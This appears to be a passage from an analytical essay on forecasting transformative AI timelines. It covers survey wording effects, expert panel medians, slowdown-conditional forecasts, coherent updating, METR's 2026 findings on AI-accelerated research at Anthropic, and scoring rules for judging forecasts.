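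Some knowledge may also be impossible to get in a laboratory. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, cites Waymo's driverless taxis, which honked at one another at night when they crowded into a parking lot. Developers find problems like this only when people use the product. The essay adds that companies keep much of the most valuable knowledge as trade secrets, so AI developers can't train on it.

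Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to be superhuman at the engineering behind large AI systems within a few years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the resulting models very different in nature. He thinks automated engineering is unlikely to lead to general superintelligence.

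The best reply to all of this is Kokotajlo's argument that the bottlenecks are themselves research problems. An automated research workforce could look for methods that learn from much less data, which would make the data shortage matter less. Humans learn most jobs from a tiny fraction of the data that AI uses, so such methods must be possible. It is hard to say whether automated researchers would find them in months or decades, and current evidence on how fast AI companies are moving is barely relevant to that question.

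A forecaster who is unsure how soon one milestone will follow another can treat the gap as having its own fast and slow branches. Suppose someone is certain that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive at the start of 2028. They give a 30% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI follows within a year and, if it doesn't, a 2% chance in each later year. Their median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is then August 2045, more than 17 years after the Superhuman AI Researcher, even though they see a large chance of it by the end of 2028.

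### From ability to economic growth

Even AI that can do nearly every job may take a long time to change the economy. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect this delay, although they think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so they don't rule out double-digit growth later.

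Comparing only the medians would miss how much this view differs from Barnett's. His median for 5% growth was 10 to 15 years away, which nearly matches their baseline. His median for 30% growth was 20 years or more away, which is beyond the period they discuss. But under the constant yearly chance used above, he would give about a 40% chance of 30% growth within 15 years, while they think even 10% growth is extremely unlikely by then.

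Scenarios from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, also suggest that 30% is a demanding threshold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen to the US economy by 2030 if AI automated different amounts of cognitive work. It doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and growth reaches 15% a year, half of what Barnett's milestone requires. People would surely call that scenario transformative, but it wouldn't meet the milestone.

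The link is weak partly because the most impressive abilities may not be the most valuable. Barnett pointed out that only a small part of the economy goes to paying biological researchers, so he expected most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work. Erdil similarly argued that scientific progress may need mathematics, but it also needs perhaps hundreds of other things, and automating one of them leaves the rest as bottlenecks. He didn't find very plausible the counterargument that research is worth far more to society than researchers earn because everyone benefits from a discovery.

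Adoption takes time too. Alexander estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster than computers did, so he halves this to get his median of 10 years. He thinks regulation is the strongest reason to expect a longer delay, though it held Waymo back by only about five years. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) goes further, arguing that no milestone a company reaches in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if AI begins to improve itself.

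These comparisons may not hold for AI that can manage its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s also had to hire people to install them, secure them and teach the staff. Alexander notes that AGI could do all of this itself, starting on the day a company signs the contract. This would shorten the delay a lot for work done on a computer, but less for anything that depends on new factories, clinical trials or a change in the law.

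Two published dates can also be further apart because one forecast assumes no slowdown in AI development and the other doesn't. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made all of its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of economic growth normally includes the chance that governments or companies slow AI down. If someone thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027 "assuming no slowdown" but also thinks a slowdown is quite likely, their unconditional date for it is later. The gap they expect between automated research and rapid growth is therefore smaller than the gap between the two published years.

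## How much of the difference comes from how the question is asked?

In an October 2023 survey, AI researchers gave two median dates 69 years apart for what looks like nearly the same event. The survey covered 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others forecast "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. That forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116.

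### Every task or every occupation

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation of occupations should therefore come at about the same time or earlier. It also doesn't require anyone to have lost a job, because both questions asked respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Doubts about whether an ability will lead to economic growth can put decades between the medians for the two, but there is little room for such doubts here. Even so, the gap between the medians for tasks and occupations was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys as well.

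Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job may have made full automation seem further away.

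In the paper's 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may answer about adoption although the instructions tell them not to. Even Sarma and colleagues make the second mistake in their 2026 review of AGI forecasting. They write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording.

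The table combines the survey's published years with some from Adamczewski's reanalysis of the data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). He puts the occupation median slightly earlier, in 2110.

| Chance | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 |

The task and occupation forecasts reach 10% only ten years apart. Around 2050, and again around 2110, the occupation forecast is about 30 percentage points below the task forecast. That is a big difference in probability, but it puts the medians 69 years apart only because the occupation curve is so flat near 50%.

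The assumption about science can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The task forecast gives just over a 50% chance by 2051, while the occupation forecast gives 20%. If the assumption were the only difference, respondents would have to believe that a disaster would prevent at least 60% of the cases in which machines would otherwise be ready by then. Few AI researchers are likely to be that pessimistic. Most of the gap probably comes from people picturing different things when they read the two questions.

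### A year or a probability

The survey also asked each question in two formats. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the event would happen within 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years. Adamczewski lists the median answers before any curve fitting.

| Event | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
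| Every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

When asked when machines will be able to do every task, the typical person who answered in years gave a 50% chance of it happening within 20 years, while the typical person who answered in probabilities gave 30%. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the median was 17 years away (2040) for people who gave years and 34 years away (2057) for people who gave probabilities. The headline year of 2047 comes from giving the two formats equal weight.

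Nobody knows which format is more accurate. One plausible reason they give different results is that asking for years assumes the chance will eventually reach 90%. Someone who doubts this has to write "never" or make up a year, whereas someone who gives probabilities can just never go above 50%. If this is right, answers given as years understate the chance that transformative AI arrives very late or never. A forecaster can guard against this by answering in both formats and working out why the answers disagree.

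Wording can affect estimates of small probabilities far more. In a separate study, college graduates' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. In *FAQ*, a post about her survey's methods, Grace (2025) notes that researchers have seen an effect this extreme only once, but she lists inconsistency between question formats among the survey's main limitations.

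She also ran a new edition of the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, hadn't posted the results on its blog by May 2026. They would be useful because the 2023 answers predate most of the recent progress in AI.

### The 2026 expert panel

A more recent forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them about an AGI that anyone can buy and that meets two conditions:

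- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

The panel's median of 2050 is conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance, so multiplying the conditional probability for a given year by 80% gives the unconditional probability.

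| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore around 2057, seven years after the date in the institute's headline.

These overall figures are only approximate, because multiplying the median answers to two questions may not give the median of the experts' own overall chances. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, in the same order, a 20%, 50% and 60% chance of arriving by 2050 if it comes before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances by 2050 are 19%, 40% and 30%, which have a median of 30%. The institute could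 avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

The panel's late median comes from a low yearly chance from the start, not from a large chance soon followed by a long tail. Its numbers imply an average yearly chance of about 1.7% until 2039, 2.6% from then to 2050, 2.7% from 2050 to 2065 and 2% for the rest of the century. At 1.7% a year, the chance within five years is only about 8%.

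The event is also slightly unusual because it happens when most panelists agree that AGI exists. If experts argue for years about whether a system qualifies, the panel's date will be later than the date the system first met the definition. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by that year is about 40%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave only 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. But that event depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, so the higher forecast may not entirely reflect a change of mind about AI.

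### A share of the panel or a chance?

The same panel provides a good example of how a small change in wording can change what an answer means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on its first surveys, describes three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

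But the institute had actually asked the experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would answer "23%", and so would one who thinks there is a 23% chance that the entire panel will choose it. The first expert may be certain that rapid progress won't happen but expect some colleagues to be easily impressed.

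The 23% figure doesn't conflict with the panel's 20% chance of AGI by 2039, because the 23% isn't the chance of rapid progress by 2030. In 2026, the institute asked when the rapid scenario would happen, which would allow a better comparison, but the highlights it published in June don't include the answer.

A third number from the panel is harder to interpret. In the 2026 survey, the experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, which is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. The 35% is well above their 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They may think that AI can transform society before it meets the AGI definition. But the 35% is an average across experts, while the 20% comes from medians, and a minority with very high probabilities can raise an average without changing the median.

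### Whose forecast is the panel's?

A group's median usually doesn't represent a typical member's full probability distribution, though people often read it that way. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines a group's forecast as the median of the forecasters' individual medians. In its earlier survey, the median year for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, so about half of the participants had a median of 2030 or earlier. We can't tell from this how much probability any of them put on 2027 or on 2060.

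Suppose three members of a ten-person panel are confident that transformative AI will arrive in mid-2029, give or take a year or so. The other seven expect it around January 2060, with 80% intervals from 2050 to 2070. Each member's distribution has a single peak.

| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2031 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three | 99% | mid-2029 |
| Each of the seven | almost 0% | January 2060 |
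| Average of all ten members' probabilities | 30% | 2055 |
| Median of all ten members' probabilities | almost 0% | January 2060 |

The average of the panel's ten forecasts peaks in 2029 and again in 2060, with almost no probability in the late 2030s. It gives a 30% chance within five years and a median decades away, although no panel member holds both views. Taking the median of the ten probabilities instead removes the near-term chance, because the three optimists are a minority.

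Both methods are acceptable. Someone who trusts all ten members equally can adopt the average as their own forecast, much as Ord suggested doing with the three forecasters of 2023. But a published average doesn't show whether the forecasters are individually unsure or just disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that individual uncertainty and disagreement contribute about equally to the total variation in its experts' forecasts.

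Adamczewski looked at the probabilities that researchers in the 2023 survey gave for full automation of labour by 2080 and by 2100. He found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average for 2100 is close to 50%, but few researchers gave an answer near that.

Grace and colleagues had averaged the respondents' probabilities. Adamczewski took the median instead and combined the task and occupation questions, which gave 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. On every milestone he checked, the median probability was lower than the average in the early years and higher in the later ones, so it put less probability on both the near term and the distant future. He isn't at all confident that the median is the better choice. He also couldn't average the years themselves, because the survey team had recorded "never" as 100 million years. That made the average answer for when full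 automation would reach a 50% chance 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70 years.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

The AI Futures Project, Alexander and Todd all give medians that assume no major deliberate slowdown. To remove this assumption, a forecaster needs the chance of a slowdown, s, and the chance of transformative AI by a given date both without a slowdown (A) and with one (B). The overall chance is

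(1 − s) × A + s × B

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, spread evenly over 2027–2029. The table shows the result for two different yearly chances after 2029. For simplicity, each is the same with or without a slowdown.

| Chance of a slowdown | Overall chance by the end of 2029 | Median if the later yearly chance is 10% | Median if it is 1.5% |
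|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | mid-2029 | mid-2029 |
| 10% | 55% | September 2029 | September 2029 |
| 30% | 45% | November 2030 | April 2036 |
| 50% | 35% | mid-2032 | May 2047 |

A forecaster can have a median of 2029 "assuming no slowdown" and an overall median of 2047 without changing their view of the technology. The difference is large only if they think the yearly chance of transformative AI is low after a slowdown begins. Someone who expects AI to keep advancing quickly after a short pause would give medians that differ by a few years at most.

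Removing the assumption that nobody slows AI down is harder if slowdowns are most likely when AI is advancing fastest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI would become transformative by 2030 if nobody intervened. In 60% of the cases where it would, governments become alarmed and delay it past 2030. In the cases where it wouldn't, AI is unimpressive and nobody tries to slow it.

The chance by 2030 is then 50% in a hypothetical world where nobody intervenes, which is how the AI Futures Project uses its assumption. Among the cases where nobody actually intervenes, it is only 20 out of 70, or 29%, because people intervene in most of the fast cases. The overall chance is 20%. Multiplying the 50% by the 70% chance of no slowdown would give 35%, which is far too high.

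## How should the forecast change as years pass, and can it be shown wrong?

Suppose the forecaster in the running example reaches January 2032 and transformative AI hasn't arrived. The 30% chance they gave to the first five years no longer applies, and the yearly chance is now 1.5%. Their median moves from 2054 to November 2077, even though only five years have passed. The new median follows from the original forecast, so the forecaster doesn't have to change their mind to reach it.

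After a quiet year, the forecaster removes that year's probability and scales up the rest to total 100%. If 2027 is quiet, 94 percentage points remain, and the new median is the date by which half of those, or 47, have accumulated. The years 2028 to 2031 contribute 24 points, and later years supply the other 23 by May 2058.

| If it has not happened by January | Chance within the next five years | Median |
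|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | April 2054 |
| 2028 | 27% | May 2058 |
| 2029 | 23% | September 2062 |
| 2030 | 18% | May 2067 |
| 2031 | 13% | June 2072 |
| 2032 | 7% | November 2077 |

Each year before 2032 that passes without transformative AI moves the median four or five years later. After that, each such year moves the median exactly one year later, because the yearly chance is constant.

Other people can use the middle column to check on the forecaster. Someone with this distribution can't still say "30% within five years" in 2032 unless they have learned something that raised the chance, whereas someone who believes in a constant yearly chance of 6.9% can say it every year. Forecasters could avoid a lot of suspicion by publishing a table like this in advance.

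### Medians can drift, but probabilities can't

A coherent forecaster's probability for a fixed event must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. In January 2027, for example, the forecaster gives a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031, including a 6% chance that it arrives during 2027. Arrival in 2027 would raise the probability to 100%. If it doesn't arrive that year, which has a 94% chance, the probability would fall to 24/94, or 25.5%. The average is 0.06 × 100% + 0.94 × 25.5%, which is 30% again. The probability will most likely fall, but the small chance of a large rise exactly balances this. A forecaster who expected the average to be 35% should already give 35%.

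This rule doesn't apply to medians. A year from now, the same forecaster will either have a median of May 2058 or have seen transformative AI arrive in 2027. The average of these dates, weighted by their probabilities, is mid-2056, more than two years after the current median. Over five years, the expected drift is about nine years.

In their 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Matthew Barnett asked Ege Erdil whether he had moved to significantly longer timelines at any point in the previous three years. If every change had shortened Erdil's timelines, Barnett reasoned, Erdil could predict the direction of the next one, and perhaps he should "update all the way" immediately. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his forecast often enough to suspect a bias. Before he knew much about AI, he might have put 30% yearly growth 200 years away, while Barnett would have said the late 21st century. Barnett suggested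 that they might have started with different forecasts and then reacted to the evidence in the same way.

Barnett is right that a predictable drift in probabilities would be a mistake, but Erdil's probabilities changed less than his medians suggest. His median for AI that could do any remote job was 40 years away in November 2023 and about 30 years away in the podcast, so it moved from about 2063 to about 2055. The formula that fits his 2023 numbers already gave about a 44% chance by 2055, only 6 points below the 50% implied by his new median.

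Coherence also limits how often a forecaster's probability should rise to a given level. If it starts at p, the chance that it ever reaches a higher value x is at most p/x, since otherwise its average later value would be above p. Erdil's rise from 44% to 50% isn't suspicious, because a rise like that can happen up to 88% of the time. A rise from 5% to 50% should happen at most one time in ten. Several rises that large on unrelated questions would be good evidence that the forecaster's starting probabilities are too low.

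Erdil's timeline has since shortened again. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil now gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The explosion and full automation are different events, but if full automation quickly followed the explosion, his yearly chance would average about 10% until 2029 and 4% from then until 2040. His April 2025 essay implied a nearly constant yearly chance, so his forecast has moved towards the pattern in the running example, where the yearly chance starts high and then falls, even though his median has also moved earlier.

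### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

The forecaster in the table above learns only whether transformative AI has arrived. Real forecasters also see how fast AI is improving, so their medians can move earlier even in a year when transformative AI doesn't arrive.

The AI Futures Project's medians moved later during 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. The first two revisions in 2026 were mainly about the Automated Coder milestone.

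| Forecaster | Median in January | Median in April | Median in August | 80% interval in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | not given | not given | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mostly to progress on METR's time horizons. They had thought time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its measurements and tested new models, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he lowered the task length to one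 year.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* sets out a method that the group had come to prefer by August. It starts from "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The forecasters subtract 1, so that zero means no speedup, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Extrapolations from revenue and from time horizons gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident.

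Lifland's August forecast had a very long tail. He gave a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070, according to the group's published percentiles. His yearly chance averaged about 18% before the median and 4% in the four decades after it. He had set his forecast later than the model's output, partly to allow for mistakes in the model. Halstead also thought the model was too confident, and cut its 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%.

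The third revision came in November and was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

### What METR found at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation by a small METR team. The team studied Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, read employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its headline result was that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. This was measured on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks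 into one score.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only public models could argue that there was one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased internal models rule out that reading.

METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing research work, but thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. Readers can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

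A doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and didn't see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. AI capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 2 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double.
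2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their speed-up must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it might have to be about 10 times.

Anthropic staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times in informal polls, close to her result.

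Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, research speed-up had been one of the measures that lagged well behind that scenario. They then forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Assuming the recent pace continued without further acceleration, they got July or September 2027. Their other simple methods gave dates up to mid-2028.

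They also took their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median in those futures was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because that ruled out futures in which the speed-up was growing faster.

The February date deserves less weight than the simpler estimates. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under the model. The filtered forecast therefore relies on the rarest futures from a model that had just missed something important. The forecasters looked for the fault but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

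### Did forecasters react too strongly?

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with them. He doubts that automated research would quickly lead to general ability, and he thinks METR may have given AI too much credit. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not compute for experiments. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because companies have good reason to give more compute to researchers who become more productive.

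He also finds the reported speed-ups implausible. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this would make researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%. He expects the true figure to be higher, but not by much.

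The OpenAI question compares new AI with older AI, so it leaves out the help researchers were already getting from GPT-5.2. Even allowing for that, 1.3 is very far from 10. That gap is a serious problem for Cotra's reconstruction but a smaller one for METR's measurement, since METR treated the staff polls as very loose evidence. If researchers are only slightly faster, either something else is driving the doubled pace or the pace hasn't doubled. One plausible cause is a shift of compute towards experiments. Anthropic couldn't keep increasing the share for experiments for long, so if that is the cause, extrapolating the recent pace to 2027 would be a mistake.

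Tadepalli also cites as evidence Google DeepMind's return to the frontier with its latest Gemini models. DeepMind's published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI help with research were decisive, DeepMind should have found it hard to catch up. He accepts, though, that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people reacted late. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document about its Opus 5.5 model. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly, and he argues that anyone who had to change theirs a lot had probably made a mistake earlier. But in his later post, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If there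 is no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

A large change in a forecast doesn't prove that the earlier one was careless. Suppose a forecaster gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 15% chance before 2028. They also think there is a 4% chance that METR will report something this dramatic, and that such a report would raise their 15% to 50%. To be coherent, they must plan to lower it to about 13.5% on average if METR reports anything else. The small chance of a 35-point rise is balanced by the large chance of a 1.5-point fall. Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", but this kind of asymmetry is fine as long as 4% was a reasonable estimate. Mowshowitz argues that it wasn't, given what Anthropic had already published, and he seems to be right about that.

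Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind over about three months. He writes that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year". He cites METR's report and Anthropic's figures for the share of its AI research that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. But a lot of the change came from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, in 2026.

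In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI every day at work and sees nothing like what the essay describes. He agrees that it is wrong to assume a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, and he still argues that AI's poor ability to learn on the job makes it less useful. His forecast changed because he now thinks AI research can be automated first.

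### Can a broad forecast fail?

A forecast can do better or worse than another even if it seems to allow for any outcome. For example, a forecast that gives transformative AI a 30% chance in the next five years and spreads the other 70% over a century can be compared with one that gives it a 5% chance in the same five years.

Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving within five years and a second gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the first had given that outcome a 70% chance and the second 95%, so the evidence favours the second by 95/70, or 1.36 to 1. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should then put 58% on the second having the better model. If transformative AI does arrive in that time, the evidence favours the first by 30/5, or 6 to 1, and the same person should put 86% on the first.

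Five years without transformative AI are therefore weak evidence against the 30% forecast. If the same two people also gave 30% and 5% to other, unrelated events, it would take eight failures in a row to favour the second person's forecasts by more than 10 to 1.

The late part of the forecast is even harder to test. Ten years without transformative AI favour a yearly chance of 1% over one of 2% by only 1.11 to 1, yet in the running example using 1% instead of 2% moves the median 17 years later, from 2048 to 2065. Nobody alive today is likely to see good evidence about which median was the better forecast, unless transformative AI arrives well before 2048.

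Forecasting tournaments use *scoring rules* to compare people over many questions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. In this example, the 30% forecast has the better expected score if the true chance is above 17.5%, and the 5% forecast does if it is below.

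The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the ratios above. Spreading probability widely protects a forecaster from a terrible score but also rules out a very good one. In the running example, 2029 has a probability of only 6%, so if transformative AI arrives that year, a forecaster who gave it 30% is ahead by a ratio of 5 to 1.

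### Milestones that come sooner

A forecaster with a fast branch and a slow branch can make the forecast much easier to test by saying what each branch implies for the next year or two. Suppose the forecaster in the running example names a milestone for 2027 that has an 80% chance of happening in the fast branch and a 20% chance in the slow branch. If it happens, the near-term share rises from 30% to 63%. If it doesn't, the share falls to 10%. Ignoring the time that passes in between, the median moves to December 2030 in the first case and to early 2071 in the second. If the forecaster had named no milestone, a year without transformative AI would have lowered the chance of its arrival by the end of 2031 only from 30% to 25.5%.

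This works only if the milestone is much more likely in one branch than in the other. If AI will probably master a benchmark in both branches, its doing so is little evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of such near-term forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

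| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
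| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Todd and most others: none yet | none yet |

Todd made his two worst mistakes on the benchmarks. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When AI improves steadily, a score that doubled from 2% to 4% tends to double from 10% to 20% in a similar time, rather than rise only to 12%. His forecast for revenue may turn out to be too high.

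Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI did it in September 2026. The median alone doesn't show how wrong the researchers were, because a forecaster could have given 2054 and still thought a solution within two years fairly likely. Todd's own forecast is easier to judge, because he had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. Somebody who had said 35% would have put five times as much probability on what happened.

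One acceleration in AI progress probably explains most of the benchmark results and some of the revenue, so the five bad forecasts shouldn't count as five independent failures. They are still strong evidence against late medians that assumed AI's abilities would improve slowly. They are much weaker evidence against forecasters who expect a long delay between those abilities and economic change, since most people were right that GDP and employment wouldn't have moved much by now.

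The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had a similar experience in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of December had already happened, with more than seven months of the year left.

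The panel also forecast when AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the best models could do three-hour tasks in September 2026 and the length keeps doubling every four months, they will reach eight hours in early 2027. A result that early would count against a forecaster who had put little probability on it, whatever their median year.

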